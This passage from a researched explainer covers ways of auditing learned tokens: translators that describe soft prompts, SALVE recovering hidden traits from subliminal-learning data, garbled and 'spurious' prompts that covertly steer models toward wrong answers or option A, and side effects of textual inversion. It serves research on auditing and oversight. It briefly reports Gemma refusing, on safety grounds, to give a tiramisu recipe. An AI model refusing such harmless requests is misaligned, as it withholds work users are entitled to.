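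The translator also gave good descriptions of weak soft prompts, contrary to the trend that Ramati and colleagues found. It named all five labels (pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow) for a prompt that was only 41% accurate. The researchers suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instruction but the small model can't carry it out. Alternatively, the translator may detect one or two labels and guess the rest, since every list it trained on was a family of related words. It did worse on an odder family, "gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar", with a reported recall of 0.6 even though the soft prompt was 93% accurate.

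A second translator was trained on more general tasks, such as summarising and generating questions. There were only 539 of these tasks, each with a written instruction and ten paraphrases. On 96 new tasks, the translator's descriptions overlapped weakly with the true instructions. They scored 0.238 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT. Their cosine similarity in meaning to the instructions, measured with a separate model, was 0.427, compared with 0.269 for InSPEcT.

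Some of the translator's errors would be hard for an auditor to notice. One task was to judge whether the second half of a "because" sentence could have caused the first half. The translator correctly gave the labels as "plausible" and "not plausible", but described a task about plot holes. For the five-class film reviews, its description was fluent but completely wrong: sorting messages into invitations, calls for retweets and information. When InSPEcT fails, the output is usually obvious nonsense or a copy of one of its example tasks, so a reader knows to discard it.

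Such inventions likely come from the describer's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes and a trained describer on hidden states from ordinary text, with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the trained describer averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model also scored 0.64 when given only the original text, so these questions can't show that a describer learns anything from inside the model. In a further test, describers with knowledge the inspected model lacked used that knowledge to fill in answers.

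A soft prompt has no readable text behind it, so a model describing it can't succeed just by recovering the input. But the model can still fill gaps with its own knowledge, which might be the source of a detail like the plot holes. A useful check is to run the same procedure on an untrained soft prompt, as Ramati and colleagues did for SNLI, and distrust any content that appears in both descriptions.

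### What "32% of the original performance" means

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill also ran a plug-in test on the 96 new tasks. Their headline result is that the descriptions retain 32% of the soft prompts' performance. For each task, they sampled ten descriptions from the translator, tried each one as a written prompt on the task's training examples, and kept the best. They then tested that description on separate examples, scoring each answer by its ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answer. The selected descriptions averaged 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts.

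| What the model received | Average overlap with correct answers | Share of the soft prompt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | about 0.70 | 100% |
| True task instruction (on the training tasks) | about 0.24 | about a third |
| Translator, best of ten descriptions | 0.22 | 32% |
| Translator, without this selection | 0.18 | about a quarter |
| InSPEcT | about 0.09 | 13% |

The true instructions also reach only about a third of the soft prompts' score, so even a perfect statement of the task would score far below the soft prompts. The 32% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a soft prompt's content the translator recovers. Much of the gap may come from format. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can learn exactly how answers should look, and ROUGE-L gives little credit to a correct answer in different words.

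A generic prompt that gives no information about the task also gets some answers right, so the descriptions should be compared with that prompt rather than with zero. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the generic prompt, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's. This is good evidence that most of the translator's descriptions contain something true about the task.

The test is less informative about side effects, because a description and a soft prompt can have the same average score while making different mistakes. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* lists a stricter test that directly compares the model's outputs under the two prompts. If a soft prompt made the model's answers curt or biased and its description did not, this comparison could detect the difference even when both scored equally well on the task.

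### Why a translator may leave out what an auditor wants

The translator's training creates a deeper problem. Let $P$ be a soft prompt, $d$ the written description of its task and $\phi$ the translator's weights. Training looks for the weights that make the written description as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(P,d)}\big[-\log p_{\phi}(d\mid P)\big]$$

The task's designer provides the description $d$, which states what they intended. In the invented politeness example from earlier, the training text for all three vectors would be "answer politely", including for the one that also makes the model give short answers and miss bugs in code. If the translator mentioned the shortness, its output would no longer match $d$ and its loss would rise. Training therefore penalizes the translator for reporting unintended effects, so a translator that matches $d$ more accurately might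 be worse at revealing them.

The researchers acknowledge part of this, noting that a soft prompt probably encodes more than a description of its task, and that their translator learns to describe the task but not how the prompt solves it. Every test scored the translator's descriptions against the intended task, either directly or through performance on it, so a translator could have scored perfectly while missing every shortcut.

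They propose building new tasks out of smaller ones that the translator already recognises. A sentiment task might include counting how often a negative word appears, and the target description would list every part. This would produce more detailed descriptions, but the designer would still supply the details, and an optimiser can find a way to reach the right answers that the designer didn't list. A more direct fix would be to plant known shortcuts in the training datasets and name them in the target descriptions, then test the translator on kinds of shortcut it has not seen.

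### Searching for a description that fits the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts use no intended descriptions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They study subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that is not visible in that output. They instructed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers. They wanted to know whether anyone could recover the animal from the numbers.

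Their method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the model predict the numbers. The soft prompt replaces the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. The researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. The reply is often generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the description sentence by sentence. In each round it samples up to 64 candidates, puts each one in place of the soft prompt, and keeps the four that best help the model predict the numbers.

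Eighteen of the 20 descriptions that SALVE produced named the right animal. Seven methods that search for a text without asking the model to describe a soft prompt never named it in 140 runs. Given SALVE's descriptions as instructions, the model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instruction and 4% with no instruction. The descriptions also closed about three quarters of the gap in prediction loss between no instruction and the original instruction.

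This is stronger evidence for auditing than the translator's scores, because a person reading the data would have missed the hidden trait. SALVE also checks each candidate description against the data as it goes, so it can reject a fluent but wrong description in favor of one that predicts the numbers better.

The task was favourable in one respect, though, because a short written instruction had produced the data. The researchers prove that, in theory, no other system prompt fits such data better than the instruction that produced it. The failed attempts to replace Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt with written instructions suggest that an ordinary soft prompt may have no written equivalent.

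A second experiment used real data. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that together push a model towards flattery or malice, although the pairs look unrelated to either. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three attempts gave a description from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Descriptions from randomly chosen pairs almost never allowed this. But the descriptions also contained invented claims unrelated to the trait, such as "I'm very judgmental about carbs" in one about flattery.

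The researchers say that nobody understands well how models describe soft prompts, and that a single description may reflect only a dataset's most salient effects. A small side effect would be easy to miss. SALVE also needs the training data to score its candidates, which a company selling a soft prompt might not hand over. An auditor could instead generate answers with the soft prompt and score the candidates on those, but this would cover only the inputs the auditor thought to try.

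## Text prompts that work although their wording does not explain why

Nearest-word readings, describers and translators are all meant to turn a learned token into real words, on the assumption that the right words would show an auditor what the token does. Prompts made entirely of existing vocabulary test that assumption because they need no decoding. Researchers have found many such prompts that work well even though a reader could not tell from the wording what they do.

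### Garbled prompts that imitate natural ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unintelligible text that makes a model behave as it does under a natural prompt. They measured the difference between a natural prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r\mid p^*)-\log P(r\mid p)\big]$$

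Here $r$ is a reply that the model writes when given $p^*$. The bracket compares how probable that reply is under each prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over replies. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every possible reply the same probability.

The first term does not depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. The group sampled 100 replies to the natural prompt and looked for the text that made them most probable:

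$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log P(r_i\mid p)$$

A developer could train a soft prompt with the same objective by making small changes to its numbers, but a text prompt can only change by whole tokens. The group therefore used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position, tries some of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

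The researchers ran the search for 100 instructions with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They also showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it to guess the prompt. When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, it ended closer to the original than the guess was in 92% of cases. When it started from arbitrary tokens, the figure was 54%. Two examples:

| Original instruction | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence of the garbled prompt |
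|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |

Without its few non-Latin letters, the garbled prompt about stars reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Its divergence of 4.4 means a typical reply to the original instruction is about $e^{4.4}\approx 80$ times less probable under the garbled prompt than under the original. For GPT-4's guess, the factor is about 12 million. These factors are for whole replies, in which small differences at each word multiply. "Twin" is therefore an exaggeration, but the garbled prompt is a much closer match than a sensible paraphrase, partly because paraphrases lose details. GPT-4's guess about soil, for instance, leaves out the request for exactly two ways.

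The garbled prompts also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4 graded how well each reply answered the original instruction. Vicuna-7B itself got the top grade on 71 of the 100 prompts, Google's Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. This is a looser test than KL divergence, because a reply can answer the question without resembling Vicuna's replies. Many of the prompts also kept key words such as "aerate soil", so a capable model could guess the request much as a person would.

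### How much of the garble a reader can explain

Melamed and colleagues tested whether a few recognisable words explain a garbled prompt's effect by replacing one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word. These replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more in garbled prompts than in natural ones, so the odd tokens seem to matter too, and an auditor probably can't ignore them.

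Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more in such prompts that a reader could explain. They searched for ten-token prompts that make a model continue with one exact phrase, and studied 208 of them on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others had only a few possible substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

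The last token was the hardest to remove or replace, and it often led naturally into the continuation. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". In another, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The researchers could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation.

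The two groups measured different things, so their results are compatible. KL divergence is nonzero whenever the probabilities shift, while Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely continuation changed. A token can leave that continuation unchanged and still make other replies more or less likely, which would matter to an auditor looking for side effects.

The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the tokens they thought replaceable, so their judgements were better than chance. But they had already seen the continuation, whereas an auditor usually has to predict the output from the prompt, which is harder.

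A language model may read such text better than a person can. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, garbled short passages and then asked plain questions about them. GPT-4o's accuracy was:

| Passage | Facts about invented things | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% |
| Garbled by the search | 88% | 53% |
| Words shuffled, with special characters inserted | 61% | 25% |

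An auditor could therefore ask a model to translate a garbled prompt, but a prompt optimised only for its effect may have no translation. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, searched specifically for strings that two other models could translate back into the original.

### Different activity inside the model

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared handwritten prompts, machine-made text prompts and soft prompts on recalling facts, such as the continent an island belongs to. One machine-made prompt put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place and beat reasonable handwritten wordings. In OPT-1.3b, the larger of the two models tested, average accuracy was 29% with handwritten prompts, 46% with machine-made text and 58% with soft prompts. The machine-made text had about 75 times the perplexity of the handwritten prompts.

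The researchers then recorded which of the model's internal units became active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. In OPT-1.3b, handwritten prompts that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between handwritten and machine-made text prompts, and about zero between handwritten and soft prompts.

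In a plug-in test, a written description may produce the same answers as a soft prompt even though the model arrives at them differently. The two could then produce different answers on inputs outside the test, but the experiment didn't check whether they do. The units most typical of soft prompts responded mainly to punctuation, unusual characters and fragments of code, and Kervadec and colleagues could not explain how these units help a model name a continent.

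Both models in the previous study were small, but *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) reports a similar separation between garbled and natural text in a range of newer open models. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from a few features of the model's activity, even though the outputs were similar. The researchers expected switching off those features to do more damage to the garbled prompts, but in most layers it affected both kinds about equally. The activity is distinctive, but this is not good evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for garbled text.

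### Fluent prompts about something else

Garbled text at least looks suspicious. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for fluent prompts that appear to have nothing to do with the task. Their method needs only the target model's answers:

1. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model writes 24 candidate prompts, under orders to avoid the task's subject and any advice on solving it.
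2. A filter rejects candidates that contain forbidden words, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics.
3. The target model answers training questions under each candidate, and the five most accurate candidates become the models for 24 new ones.
4. After three rounds of this, the best candidate on a separate set of questions wins.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The second column is for the best of seven standard prompts, such as a request to think step by step. The third is for PromptWizard, a program that tailors a relevant prompt to each benchmark.

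| Target model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

For the two small models, the spurious prompts were no better than the best standard prompt. The largest model gained the most from them. When prompted to act as an archivist who burns each question until one symbol survives, it scored 92% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 83% using PromptWizard.

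Much of this gain may come from shorter answers. The experiments cut off every answer at 256 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could run out of room before answering. Many of the winning prompts, including the archivist's, call for few words and a single final answer. One prompt, which the group used for all seven benchmarks, tells the largest model to discard everything but the result. The model averaged 73.3% with it, as high as with prompts tailored to each benchmark. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison with a longer limit, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from brevity.

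Prompts made mostly of gibberish fit this explanation too. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model scored 55% with these prompts, compared with 54% with the fluent spurious prompts and 41% with the best standard prompt. The gibberish prompts still contained some English, such as "No extra text" and a rule for formatting the answer.

But brevity does not explain every case. On harder mathematics, the highest-scoring prompt for the same model casts it as a scribe and asks it to describe the scratching quill and the smell of ink. A reader would have no reason to expect this wording to help, but the prompt scored 46%, while the best standard prompt scored 34%.

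### Steering by metaphor

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that make a model choose option A whatever the question. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose A 74% of the time with such a prompt and 24% of the time when told outright to pick the first answer. For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 99.9% and 90%.

Prompts meant to produce wrong answers had more mixed results. The largest model normally gets about 96% of OpenBookQA right. A spurious prompt made it answer 81% of the questions wrong, while a direct instruction made it answer 92% wrong. On GPQA, the two smallest models were wrong 79% to 81% of the time, little more than the 75% expected from guessing among four options. With spurious prompts meant to elicit prime numbers, the largest model gave them only 15% of the time, compared with 66% under a direct instruction.

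The wording of these prompts explains more of their effect than the word "spurious" suggests. One option-A prompt describes a cave where only the first breath makes a visible cloud, and adds that the first option is "the only presence felt". A prompt for wrong answers presents the option that fits perfectly as a trap. The model that wrote the candidate prompts had instructions to hint at the behaviour without naming it. With gibberish prompts instead, the largest model chose A on only 57% of GPQA questions, down from 99.7%, so much of the effect came from the hints.

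The group's test against random text misses this. They turned each prompt into a vector and compared it with a description of the task. The spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the task as unrelated passages were, such as one about restoring a lighthouse lens. This shows that the prompts don't describe the task, but their content could still affect the behaviour. For example, a metaphor about first breaths has little in common with a description of a medical exam but can still indicate which option a model should pick. The test also didn't measure accuracy when the random passages were used as prompts. The researchers would have to give such passages the same rules about length and format and run the benchmarks again to find out how much any unrelated text would help.

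### Readable words and explained effects

A readable prompt can produce the right output without being the prompt that output came from. Nando Tezoh and colleagues worked backwards from answers to fluent questions. One original question was who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, but their method returned a question about a 2018 award for the best men's player. The model answered "Roger Federer" to both, although the questions are different and need not have the same answer.

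The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. With the same spurious prompt, OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on grade-school mathematics, while the smallest Qwen model scored 38%, compared with 53% when it had a prompt of its own. An auditor who tested the shared prompt on one model would have learned little about its effect on the other.

Decoding a learned token into words would still be useful. An auditor could search the text for forbidden instructions, try it on other models and change one word at a time, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did with "Phoenix" and "Toronto". Explaining an effect requires being able to predict it before running the model. Someone who understands the role of "Phoenix" can predict what "Toronto" will do, but no one could have predicted the effect of the scribe and his quill from the text alone. If a learned token decoded perfectly into the scribe prompt, the auditor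 could read every word but would still need experiments to discover its effects.

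## Learned pseudo-words in image generators

Experiments on learned tokens are easiest to judge in image generation, where many side effects are visible in the picture. For example, if a pseudo-word trained on photographs of a mug also adds the kitchen table from those photographs, the table will be obvious when a user asks for the mug on a beach. Most work on such pseudo-words builds on textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022.

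### How textual inversion works

The generator is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains, with the prompt guiding each step. It learned to do this by predicting the noise that its developers had added to pictures. Textual inversion repeats that exercise on three to five photographs of one object, with everything frozen except one embedding:

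1. Pick a photograph and compress it into a grid of numbers $z$, the form in which the generator works.
2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, where the step number $t$ sets the amount of noise.
3. Put the pseudo-word into a neutral sentence $y$ from a fixed list, such as "a photo of a ___" or "a close-up photo of the ___".
4. Let the frozen model predict the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and the sentence.
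5. Adjust the pseudo-word's embedding $v$ slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

In symbols:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y;v))\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $c_\theta$ is the text encoder, which turns the sentence into vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network that predicts the noise. Gal and colleagues started $v$ from a rough description of the object, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and trained it for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours.

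Nothing in the formula marks which part of a photograph is the object. Writing $\hat\epsilon$ for the predicted noise, the error is a sum over all positions in the grid:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert_2^2=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{object}}(\epsilon_i-\hat\epsilon_i)^2+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}}(\epsilon_i-\hat\epsilon_i)^2$$

If the mug stands on the same table in every photograph, a vector that also describes the table lowers the training loss. The neutral sentences don't mention the table, so only the pseudo-word can supply it. Varied backgrounds help, because one vector can't describe them all, but the vector can still lower the loss by encoding a camera angle or lighting that stays the same. The hypothetical politeness token came to encode brevity in the same way.

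Gal and colleagues found that the word "doctor" produced pictures with little variety in gender and ethnicity, so they trained a replacement word on a small, more diverse set of pictures. The new word produced a more diverse range of doctors.

### Likeness against obedience to the prompt

A useful pseudo-word has to reproduce the object and still let the rest of the prompt take effect. Gal and colleagues measured both with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. To measure likeness, they generated 64 pictures from "A photo of ___" and averaged their cosine similarity to the training photographs. To measure editability, they used prompts such as "A photo of ___ on the moon" and "Elmo holding a ___", and compared the average vector of 64 pictures with the vector of the prompt text with the pseudo-word removed.

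There was a trade-off between the two scores. Embeddings that stayed close to those of real words were easy to edit but missed details of the object, while those that moved far away captured the object but produced images that left out much of the prompt. Changing the learning rate alone could move a pseudo-word along this trade-off. A survey with 1,200 responses, half about likeness to the object and half about match to the prompt, showed a similar trade-off.

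In Gal and colleagues' tests, using several vectors for one object left likeness about the same and made editing considerably worse. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, repeated the test on a later generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Going from one vector to five raised likeness but lowered the match with the prompt. They conclude that a single vector's limited capacity is not the main cause of the trade-off between likeness and prompt match.

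The two groups may disagree about likeness because they measured it differently. Kim, Shin and colleagues used DINO, a model trained on pictures alone, while Gal and colleagues used CLIP, which they caution is not very sensitive to shape. Both scores cover the whole picture, so a generator can also raise them by copying the background of the training photographs.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation*, tracked DreamBooth, a method that retrains the generator's weights, as it began to copy its training photographs. The generated images' likeness to those photographs hardly changed, even when the model had completely overfitted. Their likeness to other photographs of the same object followed the prompt-following score much more closely. Part of the "fidelity" in the trade-off can therefore be a side effect scored as a success.

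### What comes along with the object

*Decoupled Textual Embeddings for Customized Image Generation* (2023) noted that an embedding learned from only a few pictures "inevitably contains" background, pose and position. In *SEAL*, Roh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of the background carries over into generated pictures. They trained on a single picture of each cartoon-character sticker, which is the hardest case because nothing in the training data varies. They then cut the character out of the original and generated pictures and compared what was left. High similarity means that the model has reproduced the original background.

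They also tested a remedy that adds a training penalty when the pseudo-word influences areas outside the character, averages several trained copies of the vector, and restricts which of the generator's layers can change. The table gives results for 200 characters with 18 prompts each. They used a separate AI model to check whether the requested background appeared.

| Training method | Similarity to old background, without → with remedy | Requested background appears, without → with remedy |
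|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion | 0.261 → 0.238 | 78% → 91% |
| CoRe | 0.258 → 0.241 | 76% → 79% |
| UnZipLoRA | 0.214 → 0.202 | 70% → 78% |

The remedy reduced the similarity by only 6% to 9%. Without a score for two unrelated backgrounds, it is hard to say how much of the old background remained. Twenty people who compared pairs of pictures nevertheless preferred the remedy's separation of character and background about three times out of four. With CoRe, the remedy also lowered the share of pictures showing the requested action from 66% to 57%.

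All three methods also train some of the generator's weights, so the pseudo-word doesn't cause all of the leak. For plain textual inversion, Roh and colleagues report only whole-picture scores, which cannot separate the character from its background.

A pseudo-word can also become tied to the format of its training prompts. Using CoRe with the remedy, Roh and colleagues trained some pseudo-words in lists of tags, such as "standing, holding flower, purple background", and others in sentences. The tag-trained words had a likeness of 0.85 in new lists of tags but only 0.53 in sentences, a drop that a test using only tags would have missed. The sentence-trained words fell only from 0.85 in sentences to 0.81 in tags.

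Ordinary words also add things to an image that the prompt doesn't mention. According to *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), "a duck" almost always produces water and "a polar bear" appears in snow. If a pseudo-word for a toy duck produces water, the water may come from what the generator already associated with ducks rather than from the photographs used to learn the pseudo-word. A fair test would compare the pseudo-word with the plain word "duck" in the same prompts.

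Gal and colleagues trained pseudo-words for one sculpture on sets of 1 to 25 pictures and found that about five worked best. Larger sets moved the embedding further from real words and made it harder to edit, with little gain in likeness.

### How a pseudo-word crowds out the rest of the prompt

Even a pseudo-word without any background in it can stop the generator from following the prompt. The generator uses the prompt through cross-attention, in which each point of the picture divides its attention among the prompt's tokens. The shares add up to one, so a token can gain only at the expense of the others. Kim, Shin and colleagues averaged the attention $\bar A$ that each token received over the picture and over all the steps, and computed the pseudo-word's share:

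$$\text{share}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{pseudo-word}}}{\sum_i \bar A_i}\times 100\%$$

They tested 39 objects with 25 prompts each. The pseudo-word received a median of 86% of the attention, while the words for the scene together received less than 10%. When they replaced the pseudo-word with an ordinary word such as "dog", attention was spread fairly evenly. Gal and colleagues had found in their tests that long human descriptions of an object made the generator neglect the requested scene. They expected a single token to reduce this risk because it would compete less with the other words.

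The swap shows that the learned vector causes the shift in attention. The evidence that this shift makes the generator ignore the scene is weaker because it is correlational. As training went on, the pseudo-word's share of attention and the likeness rose while the match with the prompt fell.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found a cause in the text encoder, which processes the prompt before the generator uses it. Ordinary embeddings in their encoder are about 0.4 long, while learned ones often exceed 20. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports a learned vector more than 50 times as long as the average for ordinary descriptive words.

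Each layer of the encoder rescales a vector to a standard length, computes an update from it and adds the update to the original vector. A very long embedding therefore causes two problems. First, it obscures the token's position, which the encoder marks by adding a small vector $p$ to the embedding. If the embedding has length $m$ and direction $v$, the layer rescales $mv+p$, and the contribution of $p$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. A small classifier could predict a token's position perfectly from ordinary rescaled embeddings, but almost never from those learned by textual inversion.

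Second, the updates have limited size, so they barely turn a long vector. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 20 turns it by about 3 degrees, while the same update turns a vector of length 0.4 by 68 degrees. The other words in the prompt affect the pseudo-word through these updates, so a long vector hardly adapts to them. The measured difference was smaller, with the average layer turning the textual-inversion vectors by 21 degrees and vectors of ordinary length by 34.

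The group's remedy fixes the length at the vocabulary's average and trains only the direction, with a slight pull towards an ordinary word for the object, such as "dog". They compared versions of this on the generator SDXL:

| Pseudo-word | Likeness to the object | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| The same vector, shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 |
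| Ordinary length throughout, no pull | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Ordinary length, weak pull towards "dog" | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary length, strong pull towards "dog" | 0.278 | 0.688 |

Keeping the length normal during training improves the match with the prompt and slightly reduces likeness. But the last three rows show the same trade-off, now controlled by the strength of the pull, so excess length made the trade-off worse but was not its only cause.

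A pseudo-word can be unreadable even when its embedding has a normal length. In *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2024) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts. They found that a small change to the embedding of any existing word could make that word stand for an arbitrary concept. Khashabi and colleagues found something similar with soft prompts and irrelevant text. The learned embeddings also stopped working when Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues moved them to another model.

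### Separating the object from its surroundings

One approach is to give the surroundings a separate token. In 2022, Gal and colleagues tried this with sentences of the form "A photo of [object] with [this picture]", where the first token was shared across photographs and the second was different for each. They hoped the shared token would represent the object and the others would represent the backgrounds, but the loss did not reward this separation, and none of their extensions improved on the plain pseudo-word.

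Later methods add such a reason. *ConceptPrism* (2026) uses nearly the same sentence with an extra term meant to keep shared and picture-specific content apart. Li, Qu and colleagues use a segmentation program to find the object in each photograph. They train the pseudo-word on the error inside the object's outline and a background token on the error outside it, and add a loss that pushes the two tokens apart. This improved both likeness and adherence to the prompt on photographs held out from training. The background token alone produced pictures with the general look of the old background, which shows that it learned the background but doesn't show that the pseudo-word is free of it.

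An outline can't isolate every feature of a picture. Li, Qu and colleagues say that their method cannot learn a style, because a style isn't located in any one part of the picture. An outline should also fail to separate lighting from an object, because the light falls on the object itself. *TokenVerse* (2025) shows pictures in which a different method transfers a pose or lighting to a new subject, though these are examples rather than measurements.

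Kim, Shin and colleagues instead keep the pseudo-word out of the prompt. They train it in a sequence with no other words. At each step of generation, the model then predicts the noise three times: with an ordinary prompt such as "a dog in the snow" ($c_e$), with the pseudo-word alone ($c_f$) and with no prompt. The results combine as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\gamma_e\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_e)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+\gamma_f\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_f)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

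where $\gamma_e$ and $\gamma_f$ set the strength of the scene and the object. The pseudo-word no longer competes with other words for attention, and the match with the prompt rose from 0.275 to 0.300. But backgrounds from the training photographs still leaked into the pictures. The researchers stopped this with a mask that, in the later steps, applies the pseudo-word only where the object is, which raised the match slightly further, to 0.303.

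The pseudo-word's vector therefore still contained the background after training without any other words. The mask keeps the background out of the picture, but using the same vector without the mask would bring it back.

### What carries over to language models

The training objective has the same weakness in language models, because their loss sums the errors over all the words of a reply, just as the image loss sums them over all the positions in a picture.

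The problem of excess length may carry over to language models. Kim, Park and colleagues also tested two versions of SANA, an image generator that uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder. Fixing the vector's length and training only its direction raised the match with the prompt from 0.621 to 0.744 in one version and from 0.646 to 0.757 in the other, with almost no change in likeness. Gemma was encoding image prompts, so the result doesn't show that a long vector would make a chat model ignore the rest of a request.

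The best remedies for images have no direct equivalent in text. A developer can outline a mug in a photograph but can't separate politeness from brevity this way, because both are properties of the same words. The nearest substitute is matched examples like those Africa and Holmes use.

Side effects are also harder to see in text than in pictures. An unwanted table is obvious in a single picture, but a code review that leaves out a bug looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about the bug. Some side effects in pictures are hard to see too. Bias in how a generator depicts doctors, for example, shows up only when someone generates many pictures and counts who is in them.

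## New words added to a frozen chat model

A pseudo-word in an image prompt usually stands for an object, while a learned word in a chat model more often stands for a quality of the answer, such as brevity or flattery. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed such words in early 2025 both as a new control and as a way for people and models to share a vocabulary.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

Their premise is that people and models have different concepts. Even where both seem to share a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the quality of some code, their versions probably differ in detail. Some of a model's concepts may have no human counterpart. Researchers have found ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program, that went beyond what top players knew, and taught them to four grandmasters. Explaining such an idea can take a paragraph each time, whereas a word is short and combines with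 others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

An unfamiliar label also discourages wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit that tracked the tone of text fairly well. Readers will assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. If the name were invented, they would remember that they still have to find out what the unit responds to.

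One objection is that ordinary language can already describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy for regular use. This reply works better for users than for auditors, who would gladly read a long description if it were correct and gain little from a short name for something unexplained. The researchers concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to control the model, so a word with serious side effects could still pass their test.

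Researchers tested three new words on Google's Gemma. One replaced "Ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirements with the ordinary word and met them much more often with the new one. Another word was meant to make answers more varied. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became far more varied.

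The researchers meant the third word to help people learn something about Gemma. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each request. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. One informative reply was Gemma's refusal, on safety grounds, to give a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the word. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, and the training had never paired the word with "not".

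### How neologism learning works

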